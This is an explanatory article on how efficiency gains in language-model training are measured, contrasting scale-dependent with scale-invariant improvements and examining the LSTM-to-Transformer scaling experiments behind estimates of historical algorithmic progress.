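# Scale-dependent and scale-invariant efficiency gains in language-model training

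## Training compute and the idea of an efficiency multiplier

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Its predictions depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The program works through a large body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next piece, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make similar errors less likely. Developers can get a better model by using more arithmetic in training or by using the same amount more effectively. The second approach includes new network designs, better rules for adjusting the parameters, a better choice of model size, and better training text. People in the field usually call these improvements algorithmic progress.

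Algorithmic progress is usually measured by how much it reduces training compute (the arithmetic performed during training). A method that reaches the same result with half the compute has an efficiency multiplier of two. Researchers call the gain scale-invariant if the multiplier is the same for training runs of every size, and scale-dependent if it changes with the size of the run. A scale-dependent method may save almost nothing in a small experiment and a great deal in a large training run.

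### Training compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training one model, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. For an ordinary model a simple rule gives a good approximation:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training text. Training uses about two operations per parameter per token to make the prediction and about four to compute the correction.

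DeepMind, for example, trained its Chinchilla model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Six times the product of those two numbers is $5.88 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, which matches the figure in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). A single chip sustaining a thousand trillion operations a second would need almost nineteen years to perform them. The count covers only the final training run, not the developers' earlier trial runs. It also doesn't depend on the price or speed of the chips, so faster chips aren't mistaken for better algorithms.

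### Loss and the scaling curve

To measure a saving in compute, researchers compare models at a fixed level of performance, usually a fixed loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. The model's overall loss is the average over a test text, and lower is better. A model that assigned equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of 10.8, and one that always assigned a probability of 1 to the correct token would have a loss of 0.

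No model can reach a loss of 0 on ordinary text, because many different words can follow "she opened the". *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the first systematic study of these regularities in language models, concluded that improvement must eventually level off. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) introduced the terms "irreducible loss", for the part that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, and "reducible loss", for the rest.

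Over wide ranges of compute, the reducible loss falls along a power law. In the basic form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, sets out,

$$L(C) = L_\infty + kC^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, $k$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent. If one plots reducible loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, the curve becomes a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. The law is an empirical fit to a particular range of training runs, and different set-ups can have different slopes. It also assumes that developers divide the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text.

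Some actual numbers help here. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small Transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and fitted the curve

$$L(C) = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

At $10^{16}$ FLOPs the formula gives a reducible loss of 2.80 and a total loss of 4.70. Ten times as much compute brings the reducible loss down to 2.26 and the total to 4.16. Every further factor of ten removes the same proportion of the reducible loss, about 19 percent, and so a smaller absolute amount each time. To halve the reducible loss a developer would need roughly 1,700 times the compute. (The floor of 1.9 is itself an estimate. Fits to comparable collections of web text run from about 1.7 to 2.0.)

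Because the exponent is so small, improving a model through compute alone takes a lot more compute. For the same reason, algorithmic improvements look enormous when expressed as compute saved, which is relevant to the large multipliers discussed below.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose a laboratory needs $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs to train a model to a loss of 3 with its existing method, but only $10^{20}$ with a new one. The new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, so its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) defines the term with this same ratio. The gain is measured relative to the older method, called the reference algorithm, so a different reference gives a different number.

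Gundlach and colleagues write the definition so that the gain can vary with compute. Let $f(C)$ be the number such that the new algorithm with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the reference algorithm with compute $C$. For a scale-invariant improvement $f(C)$ is a constant, say $g$. The new method's curve is then

$$L(C) = L_\infty + k(gC)^{-\alpha}$$

and on logarithmic axes it is the old line moved to the left, parallel to itself. A developer can take the benefit as a saving, by reaching the old loss with $C/g$, or can keep spending $C$ and get a better model. How much better depends on the exponent. With $\alpha = 0.093$, a gain of 3 lowers the reducible loss at fixed compute by about 10 percent.

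In that formula $g$ appears only as a multiplier of $C$, so a better algorithm has exactly the same effect as a larger compute budget. Researchers call the product $gC$ effective compute. If a laboratory trains a model with $10^{22}$ real operations and uses three improvements with gains of 3, 2 and 1.5, the combined gain is 9 and the effective compute is $9 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which is how many the old method would have needed to produce the same model.

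This bookkeeping puts hardware spending and research on one scale, so forecasters can add up doublings from both. It assumes that separate gains multiply, but in tests on small models Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain well below the product of the individual ones. It also assumes that $g$ is the same at $10^{16}$ FLOPs and at $10^{23}$. If $g$ varies with compute, effective compute is $f(C) \times C$, and a statement such as "algorithms are now a thousand times more efficient" has no definite meaning without the amount of compute and the reference algorithm.

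### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes similar earlier work on image recognition by Hernandez and Brown (2020), who re-implemented public models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold.

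Ho and colleagues collected published results for more than 400 language models tested on three standard bodies of text. For 231 of these models, they had the publication date, parameter count and amount of training data that their analysis required. They fitted these data with a scaling formula in which the passing of time acts like an increase in model size and data. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every eight to nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

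Extended from 2014 to 2023, that pace compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. (The data begin in 2012, and later papers, including one by Gundlach and colleagues, give the figure for 2012–2023.) Over the same period, the physical compute used in training runs grew about a million-fold, so by this reckoning effective compute grew by a factor of 22 billion.

The estimate is historical and covers pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict general text, but not later refinements such as fine-tuning. It includes gains from better training text as well as from better algorithms, because the method cannot separate the two.

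Ho and colleagues themselves called the extrapolation naive. They found no direct saving of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, in their data. They thought such a case was unlikely to appear, because a later model would have to match an early one trained with a very large amount of compute, and early researchers probably trained few or no such models. Still, they wrote that the absence raises questions about the extrapolation. Compounding also magnifies the statistical uncertainty. Over ten years, halving the required compute every 14 months reduces it by a factor of about 380, while halving it every 5 months reduces it by a factor of about 17 million.

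Other estimates do not settle the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) mentions in a footnote, as a simple illustration, that the training time needed to reach the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is a halving about every nine months, very close to the older pace, but faster chips can also shorten training time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) puts the efficiency gain that developers share at only 7.5-fold, compared with growth of nearly 5,000-fold in frontier compute. It counts techniques particular to one developer separately, and these can change the compute needed for a given capability by as much as 61-fold, so its 7.5 and the 22,000 do not measure quite the same thing.

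### The missing factor

If algorithms really became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to list the inventions responsible. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, raised this problem in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. His best guess for recent progress, including later training phases and better data, is about tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2. Yet he observed that the two don't look very different as algorithms.

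Gundlach and colleagues tried to draw up the list by experiment. They took a small modern Transformer, undid individual inventions of the past decade to see what each had contributed, and compared the complete model with an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. All the changes they tested came to a combined gain of 7.9. They then added estimates from other papers for what they could not easily test:

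| Source of gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| All tested changes together, from LSTM to modern Transformer | 7.9 |
| Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token | about 2 |
| Better datasets | about 3 |
| Better tokenizers, which cut text into tokens | about 1.6 |
| Product | about 76 |

The items multiply to 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 of the 22,000 unexplained. They cover six of the fourteen doublings. The product of 76 is probably too high, because it counts the last three items in full although the same experiments suggest that gains overlap.

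Part of the gap may be error in the headline figure, which has a wide confidence interval. But even the slow end of that interval, a factor of 380 over ten years, is about five times 76. Part may also come from inventions missing from the list, or from better data, for which Gundlach and colleagues call the factor of 3 highly uncertain.

Their main proposal is that some of the listed inventions improve efficiency far more in large training runs than in small ones. The gain of 7.9 applies at a level of loss that a Transformer reaches with about $10^{15}$ FLOPs. On the trend line they use, notable models of 2023 took about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, over ten million times as much. They trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. They then extended the fitted curves to the 2023 level, allowed for a second scale-dependent change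 in how developers divide compute between model size and data, and estimated a total gain of 3,360, about a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000.

Ho and colleagues had partly anticipated this proposal. They warned that recent inventions might bring little or no benefit in much smaller models, and that their work gave no compelling evidence that a very small model could match a much larger one by using every modern technique. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which measures capability by test scores instead of loss, describes the same distinction using a line on a graph. Progress can raise the whole line by an equal amount or make it steeper, so that large budgets benefit most.

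The figure of 3,360 is uncertain because it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, and the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute used to train them. Over that distance, a modest error in the slope of either curve changes the result a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by a quarter in each direction, while holding the curves to the losses they had measured at $10^{16}$ FLOPs, the figure ranged from 485 to 35,860.

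The answer matters because growth models of AI research usually treat accumulated ideas as a single multiplier on training compute, the same at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues think this is a mistake, given these experiments. Forecasters use such models to predict what would happen if AI systems took over AI research, and they may be crediting researchers' ideas with gains that appeared only because training runs grew.

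## How the gain from a better algorithm can change with compute

In an appendix on definitions, Gundlach and colleagues distinguish a compute-equivalent gain function from a compute-equivalent gain multiplier. The function is the $f(C)$ introduced above, which compares two algorithms at every level of compute where they can be matched. A multiplier is the value of that function for a particular model with a particular budget, so it applies to other budgets only if $f$ is constant.

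Here $C$ is the old algorithm's compute. This choice changes the answer by a factor of ten in the main example below.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, express the same ratio as a function of the loss both models reach, then convert that loss to the old algorithm's compute. Loss is the safest index because it is the only quantity the two models share, while their compute differs by the ratio being measured.

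Measuring $f$ requires a whole curve for each algorithm, with the best settings at each point. Developers choose these settings before training, such as how far to move the parameters at each step, and the best choice changes with model size. If researchers tune the old method on small models and then reuse those settings on large ones, the old method performs further below its best as compute grows. The new method's gain then appears to grow because the old method is poorly tuned. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues fitted a separate recipe for every design they compared.

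### What an improvement can do to a scaling curve

A new algorithm can improve any of the three parameters ($L_\infty$, $k$ and $\alpha$) in a curve of the form $L = L_\infty + kC^{-\alpha}$. It can also change how developers use compute, which may alter the curve's overall shape.

Lowering the coefficient $k$ without changing the exponent gives the same gain at every scale, $(k_{\text{old}}/k_{\text{new}})^{1/\alpha}$. Chen and colleagues cite Muon, a recent rule for adjusting parameters. With the right settings, it is about 40 percent more compute-efficient than the usual rule, AdamW, across scales. If the exponent is 0.093, as Gundlach and colleagues found in their fit for Transformers, a 3 percent cut in the coefficient is enough for a 1.4-fold gain.

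If a better algorithm has a steeper exponent $\alpha$, its gain grows as a power of compute. Chen and colleagues call this the rarer kind of improvement and report their own example, a network that becomes deeper partway through training. A standard Transformer needs 1.55 times as much compute to match it at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and 1.8 times as much at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$, and they project a factor of 2.7 at $10^{25}$. The gain therefore grows by about 12 percent for every tenfold increase in compute, which would be easy to miss in a study covering only one or two sizes. The gain grows much faster when the exponent changes more. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026), which concerns programs that choose what to show a user, points out that if a new method doubles the exponent, the old one needs quadratically more compute to match it, so a 100-fold increase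 in the new method's compute requires a 10,000-fold increase in the old one's.

The floor $L_\infty$ is a property of the text, so it should be the same for every model tested on that text, but a method can have a higher floor of its own. A model that sees only the five preceding words cannot use anything earlier in the document, however much compute it has. If an older method had the same coefficient and exponent as the Transformer but its loss levelled off 0.5 higher, the gain would be about 8 when the Transformer has $10^{16}$ FLOPs, 350 at $10^{20}$, and 68,000 at $10^{22}$. Beyond about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs there would be no gain to calculate, because the Transformer would reach losses that the older method could not reach with any amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues mention this case in their appendix. If an algorithm stops improving, matching a better one would informally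 take "infinite" compute, and the function is undefined there.

The gain from a new method can also shrink because the new method itself stops improving with more compute. In distillation, developers train a model on the output of a larger one, which reproduces existing capabilities with much less compute. Epoch AI notes that this doesn't help reach higher capabilities. If the largest run so far used $10^{25}$ FLOPs, distillation can match its capabilities with less compute, but using another $10^{25}$ FLOPs on distillation will not exceed them. Multiplying the compute of the largest run by the gain from distillation would therefore overstate the effective compute available for advancing the frontier.

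Better allocation of compute changes the curve less regularly. Developers have to divide a budget between a larger model and more text, and the loss contains a separate term for each. The 2020 study *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* favoured putting most additional compute into model size, while DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper recommended increasing both in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from switching from the older rule to the later one, assuming the later one is correct. The formula gives a gain of about 2.6 when the run under the older rule has $10^{16}$ FLOPs, almost exactly 1 (no gain) at $10^{19}$, and 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$. The two rules agree in the middle of this range, but as compute increases beyond that point, the older rule falls further short of the text the model needs.

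A gain can also keep shrinking as compute grows if the new method has a lower coefficient but a smaller exponent. Suppose the old exponent is 0.093 and the new one 0.085, and that the new method has a gain of 4 at $10^{18}$ FLOPs. The gain then falls by about a fifth with every tenfold increase in compute, and the two methods break even at $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs. Above that, the new method is less efficient than the old one. Forethought cites filtering training text as a possible real example, based on work in which filtering helps at small budgets and hurts at large ones.

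Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, emphasize the opposite pattern, in which methods give little or no benefit at small scale and a large one at high compute. When they tested several such methods on two sizes of small language model, the methods did worse than the baseline at the smaller size and about matched it at the larger. This fits the pattern, but the methods might still not beat the baseline in bigger models. A gain measured at one size, whether below or above 1, is weak evidence of the gain at larger sizes.

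### The gain between two power laws

The growing case has a simple closed form. Let the old algorithm have reducible loss $k_o C^{-\alpha_o}$ and the new one $k_n C^{-\alpha_n}$, above the same floor. The old model has compute $C$, and the new model matches it with some smaller amount $C'$:

$$k_o C^{-\alpha_o} = k_n (C')^{-\alpha_n}$$

Solving for $C'$ gives $C' = (k_n/k_o)^{1/\alpha_n}\,C^{\alpha_o/\alpha_n}$, and dividing $C$ by this gives the gain:

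$$f(C) = \left(\frac{k_o}{k_n}\right)^{1/\alpha_n} C^{\,1-\alpha_o/\alpha_n}$$

If the exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is constant. If the new exponent is larger, the power is positive and the gain grows with compute. The power depends on the difference between the exponents relative to their size, so raising the exponent from 0.06 to 0.07 makes the gain grow much faster than raising it from 0.5 to 0.51.

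Gundlach and colleagues fitted $k = 39.7$ and $\alpha = 0.067$ for an LSTM, the older type of network, and $k = 86.2$ and $\alpha = 0.093$ for a modern Transformer, using very small models. These values give

$$f(C) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-4}\, C^{0.28}$$

and the gain nearly doubles (it rises by a factor of 1.9) with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

The Transformer has the larger coefficient because its line is steeper. $k$ is the reducible loss at $C = 1$, a training run of one arithmetic operation, and a steeper line extended back that far ends up higher. Comparing coefficients alone is therefore meaningless when exponents differ. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing compute by the budget at which they tuned their standard model, so their coefficient is the reducible loss at that budget.

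The closed form relies on one exponent describing each algorithm over the whole range, which is not guaranteed. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that a single exponent fits its training runs poorly. A curve with a bend fit better, with an exponent of about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. A single fitted exponent also depends on the assumed floor, and for the same runs it was 0.044 with the floor set to zero and 0.065 with a fitted floor of about 0.99.

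Comparing exponents from different papers can be seriously misleading. Suppose someone used 0.044 for an old algorithm and 0.065 for a new one, without noticing that the two studies treated the floor differently. The formula would give a gain growing as $C^{0.32}$, faster than the gain from LSTMs to Transformers, although both numbers describe the same algorithm and the same data. Exponents are comparable only if the researchers fitted both curves in the same way, on the same text, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the LSTM and the Transformer.

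### Which of the two models has the budget

How much better is the Transformer if the budget is now $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, the 2023 level for notable models on the trend line that Gundlach and colleagues use?

An LSTM trained with the full budget, as the definition of $f$ requires, has a reducible loss of 1.31. A Transformer reaches that loss with $3.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, so the gain is about 365. If the Transformer is given the budget instead, its reducible loss is 0.76. An LSTM would need $4.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs to match that, so the gain is about 3,600.

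Both figures are calculated from rounded fits, and the rounding affects them substantially. The published LSTM exponent of 0.067 could be rounded from any value between 0.0665 and 0.0675. Across that range, with the other numbers unchanged, the smaller gain varies from about 280 to 480 and the larger one from about 2,300 to 5,600.

The tenfold difference between 365 and 3,600 is not an error, though. The two calculations compare the algorithms at different levels of loss, and the gain is larger at the lower loss. If $B$ is the new model's budget, the gain is

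$$g(B) = \left(\frac{k_o}{k_n}\right)^{1/\alpha_o} B^{\,\alpha_n/\alpha_o-1} = f(B)^{\alpha_n/\alpha_o}$$

so one can get from one reading to the other by raising the gain to the power $\alpha_n/\alpha_o$, which is 1.39 here.

| Budget in FLOPs | Gain if the LSTM has the budget | Gain if the Transformer has it |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 7 | 15 |
| $10^{18}$ | 26 | 91 |
| $10^{20}$ | 93 | 540 |
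| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 365 | 3,600 |

The choice hardly matters when the gain is small and the exponents are similar. In the example from Chen and colleagues, where the exponents differ by about 5 percent, it would change a gain of 1.8 to about 1.85.

Which reading to use depends on the question. A laboratory about to train an LSTM should treat the budget as the LSTM's if it wants to know how much compute it would save by switching to a Transformer. Someone looking back at 2023 knows the Transformers' budgets and wants to know how much compute LSTMs would have needed to match them, which calls for the larger figure. The second reading also relies more on extrapolation, because it extends the LSTM curve 3,600 times further, to a training run that nobody would have attempted.

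Although Gundlach and colleagues define $f$ in terms of the old algorithm's compute, their historical totals match the reading in which the budget is the Transformer's. Their headline gain of 3,360 isn't directly comparable with 3,600, because it includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which neither fit contains. A fairer test uses only the factor of 352 they attribute to the move from LSTMs to Transformers under the older allocation rule and the factor of 3.7 they attribute to the better rule, which multiply to about 1,300. The matching fit is for their "Retro" Transformer, which lacks the later component changes. With $k = 74.9$ and $\alpha = 0.089$, it gives a gain of about 1,400 if the Transformer has the budget and only 234 if the LSTM has it.

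### Multiplying gains that depend on scale

Constant gains simply multiply, provided that the methods don't overlap in what they improve. With scale-dependent gains there is a further condition. Let $f_{12}$ be the gain from algorithm 1 to algorithm 2, and $f_{23}$ the gain from algorithm 2 to algorithm 3. Then

$$f_{13}(C) = f_{12}(C) \times f_{23}\!\left(\frac{C}{f_{12}(C)}\right)$$

After the first change, the matching model uses compute $C/f_{12}(C)$, which is much less than $C$, so the next gain has to be evaluated at that amount.

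In the three published fits, the Retro Transformer has a gain of 234 over an LSTM trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, so it matches the LSTM with $5.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs. At that smaller scale, the modern Transformer has a gain of 1.56 over the Retro Transformer, and multiplying the two gains gives 365, the correct total gain over the LSTM. Using the modern Transformer's gain at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, which is 1.97, would give 461 instead. The error is modest only because the two Transformers have nearly the same exponent. (Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between them as scale-invariant.) Errors of this kind would compound in a chain of several strongly scale-dependent improvements.

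The same problem affects how the 1,300 is divided between the network and the allocation rule. The factor of 3.7 applies when the run under the older rule has $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. But in the total, the better-allocated Transformer seems to have that budget, and the formula then gives about 7. This doesn't change the total, which depends only on the two ends of the chain. If the total of 1,300 is right, the factor left for the move from LSTMs to Transformers falls from 352 to about 190. Each invention's contribution is therefore less certain than the total, even if the fitted curves hold when extrapolated this far.

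### Dependence on the reference algorithm

A gain function that grows with compute complicates any rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of models that all use the same algorithm, a modern Transformer with a mixture-of-experts design. Each model gets more compute than the last, in line with the historical trend.

According to Gundlach and colleagues, the gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year. (The rounded fits above give 48 percent if the LSTM's compute budget grows 4.1-fold a year and 73 percent if the Transformer's does.) The gain over dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, does not grow, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts designs have a gain of 2 at every scale. Other researchers dispute that assumption. The gain over Transformers trained under the older allocation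 rule first shrinks and then grows, so its growth rate changes from year to year.

At 63 percent a year, the measured gain would grow about 130-fold in ten years even without any new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even if the gain over a fixed algorithm were certain to keep growing exponentially, this would not guarantee any progress relative to current models. They distinguish this problem with the measure from the worry that researchers may run out of discoveries, since it would remain however many discoveries they made.

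The choice of reference changes how much of the gain from a steep scaling curve is credited to the algorithm and how much to added compute, but it does not change the models themselves. In a year when compute rises 4.1-fold, the developer gets the same improvement in loss either way. With the dense Transformer as the reference, effective compute also rises 4.1-fold, and all of the improvement counts as the result of a larger budget. With the LSTM as the reference, effective compute rises about 6.7-fold, and the additional factor of 1.63 counts as algorithmic progress.

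Historical estimates that go back to 2012, including the 22,000-fold one, have to use a reference from before the Transformer. If the LSTM's curve really is that much flatter, these estimates include a gain that grows with compute, and they would have kept rising as long as training budgets did.

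## From LSTMs to Transformers: the gain that grows with compute

Most of the historical gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct depends on one finding, that the LSTM has a flatter scaling curve than the Transformer. The evidence for it comes from training runs small enough for eight GPUs.

### How the two networks process text

A long short-term memory (LSTM) network reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory, a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, learned components called gates control how much of the old memory stays, how much new information enters, and how much goes into the prediction. The network can use a name that appeared 300 tokens ago only if some trace of it has survived 300 updates.

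A Transformer keeps a separate representation of every token in its context, the stretch of text it can use for a prediction. In a step called self-attention, it compares the current token directly with each earlier one, so it can use a name 300 tokens back as easily as one three tokens back. The drawback is that long texts take much more computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

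Sanderson and colleagues attribute the Transformer's advantage in large runs mainly to parallel processing. An LSTM must process a sequence one token at a time, while a Transformer in training can process all the tokens at once. Chips that do many operations simultaneously can therefore finish a large Transformer run much sooner. But parallel processing doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it doesn't contribute to a compute-equivalent gain measured in FLOPs. It therefore can't by itself explain why the LSTM's loss falls more slowly with each additional FLOP.

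The use of distant context is a better candidate. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of the context as well as Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. The comparison matched models by parameter count instead of compute, so it doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain, but it does suggest why the gain might grow. A small model improves mostly by learning common words and short phrases, which it can predict from the last few tokens. Once a model has learned these, more of its remaining error probably comes from tokens that depend on information further back, which an LSTM is worse at keeping.

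### The scaling experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained both networks on C4, a public collection of web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. They made the networks larger mainly by increasing their width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The Transformers ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs covered a narrower range. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual recommendation, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point.

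Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012 as their baseline. They took most of its settings from a 2017 study in which Gábor Melis and colleagues carefully tuned LSTMs. It had a single layer because a two-layer version did noticeably worse at both the smallest and the largest sizes tested. LSTM researchers used to apply dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to keep the network from memorizing a small dataset. Gundlach and colleagues left dropout out. With plenty of web text it did more harm than good, and removing it lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

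They were most careful in tuning the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. For each kind of network, they tried a range of learning rates on at least four model sizes, fitted a trend, and used it to choose the rate at every size. They tuned the LSTM as much as the Transformers, then fitted the scaling curves given earlier to the best results at each level of compute. The curves have exponents of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, and a floor of 1.9 for both.

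They report the gain at two levels of loss. At a loss of 5.3, where a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, the gain is the 7.9 mentioned earlier. At 4.4, or about 80 equally likely tokens, it is 29. On the fitted line, a Transformer trained at the 2023 level of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs would have a loss of about 2.7, or 14 equally likely tokens.

Those are the figures in the revised paper. The version of November 2025 had different ones:

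| | November 2025 | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Gain at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
| LSTM to Transformer, at 2017 compute | 91 | 77 |
| LSTM to Transformer, at 2023 compute, older allocation rule | 725 | 352 |
| Total gain, 2012–2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |

Both of the small-scale gains went up in the revision, yet the total for 2023 fell by half. The extrapolation depends on how fast the gain grows, and that rate went down slightly. Between the two levels of loss, the gain rose 4.1-fold in the first version and 3.7-fold in the second. (The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues have on the listing for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still gives 6,930.)

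Even the gains of 7.9 and 29 come from the fitted lines. At a loss of 5.3, the individual training curves give a gain of 5.9 instead of 7.9. The gain of 29, at a loss of 4.4, can't be checked this way. The fitted line implies that an LSTM would need about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs to reach that loss, but the largest LSTM run used only about $10^{17}$ and should have ended with a loss near 4.8. The gain of 29 therefore depends on extending the LSTM's line to about eight times the compute of the largest run.

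### Extending the lines to 2023

The LSTM's line has to extend further than the five orders of magnitude between the largest runs and the 2023 level. To match a Transformer at that level, an LSTM would need more than $10^{25}$ FLOPs, over eight orders of magnitude more than any LSTM in the experiment used.

The earlier range of 485 to 35,860 for the 2023 total comes from making the 0.026 gap between the exponents a quarter larger or smaller while the lines still pass through the losses measured at $10^{16}$ FLOPs. When Gundlach and colleagues keep the coefficients fixed instead, they get a range of 17 to 2.16 million.

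The second range is so wide because the lines then pivot at a single FLOP, sixteen orders of magnitude below the data, so a small change in slope moves them far from the measurements. At the low end of that range, 17, the LSTM would have a loss of about 4.55 at $10^{16}$ FLOPs, lower than the Transformer's 4.70. At the high end, 2.16 million, the LSTM's loss would be about 6.2, whereas the fit to the actual runs gives about 5.3. The experiment rules out both cases, so the range from 485 to 35,860 is the credible one.

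An error of a quarter of the gap could come from a small error in the LSTM's loss. If the loss is correct at $10^{16}$ FLOPs but is 0.04 (less than 1 percent) above or below the fitted line at $10^{17}$, the LSTM's exponent changes enough to move the total to 35,860 or 485. The November 2025 version describes a fit that uses only results from $10^{16}$ FLOPs upward, so the LSTM's slope would rest on about one order of magnitude of compute.

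The Transformer's exponent has more support than the LSTM's. Gundlach and colleagues point out that *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, which used the same tokenizer and slightly different text, found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. Their own value is near the bottom of that range. But the range is 0.014 wide, more than half the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study found 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how LSTMs scale, so the LSTM exponent of 0.067 has no comparable check.

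### The baseline and the set-up

A flaw in the set-up creates a false difference in slope only if it hurts the LSTM's performance more as the models get larger. Several features of the experiment could have had this effect.

The first is tuning. The learning rate followed a trend fitted across model sizes, but the batch size (how many sequences the network processes before each adjustment) stayed at 64. Many of the other LSTM settings came from work on models of about 10 million parameters and much smaller datasets. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's scaling. As a precedent, they cite SGD, a simple adjustment rule that researchers long considered unsuitable for Transformers. In 2025, a study nearly closed the gap by changing the batch size and a few other settings.

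The training's handling of long-range context could bias the comparison in either direction. Sequences were 128 tokens long and neither network could use anything further back, so the experiment barely tested the Transformer's advantage with distant context. That would make the measured gap too small. But the LSTM's training propagated gradients back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer learned from all 128. The LSTM's memory may have carried older information forward, but it wasn't directly trained to do so. This would make the gap too large, and increasingly so if larger models depend more on distant words.

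Researchers can find regular scaling laws even with short sequences. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) used two-layer Transformers with contexts of 100 tokens to reproduce several essential results for language models. They didn't train LSTMs, so their work doesn't show whether the gap between LSTMs and Transformers would be the same with longer texts.

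Part of the difference in slope may come from the vocabulary. Both networks store a list of numbers for each of the tokenizer's 50,257 tokens, and at a width of 256 this table has about 12.9 million parameters. The recurrent layer of an LSTM of that width has only about half a million. A Transformer of the same width has around 16 million parameters outside the table, because Gundlach and colleagues gave their Transformers more layers as they made them wider. At a width of 32, the table makes up almost all of both networks. As the models grow, its share falls below half in the Transformer, but it still makes up most of the LSTM. This effect is specific to small models, since the table is a minor part of a large one. The failed trial with two layers is some evidence that extra depth wouldn't have helped the LSTM, but Gundlach and colleagues tried it only at the two ends of the range.

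The assumed floor of 1.9 matters less, provided that both networks share it. If we redraw both lines through the fitted losses at $10^{16}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOPs with a different shared floor, the gain of a modern Transformer with the 2023 budget over an LSTM is about 2,700 for a floor of 1.7 and 4,100 for a floor of 2.0, compared with 3,600 for the original fits. Changing only the LSTM's floor has a larger effect. The gain is about 1,700 if the LSTM's floor is 0.1 below the Transformer's and 8,700 if it is 0.1 above.

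Gundlach and colleagues tested the assumption of a shared floor by fitting a separate floor for each network, limited to between 1.3 and 2.2, and got values close to 1.9 each time. This is reassuring but not decisive, because all of these models were still well over 2 above the floor, which is too far away to determine it precisely.

### Other estimates of the Transformer's gain

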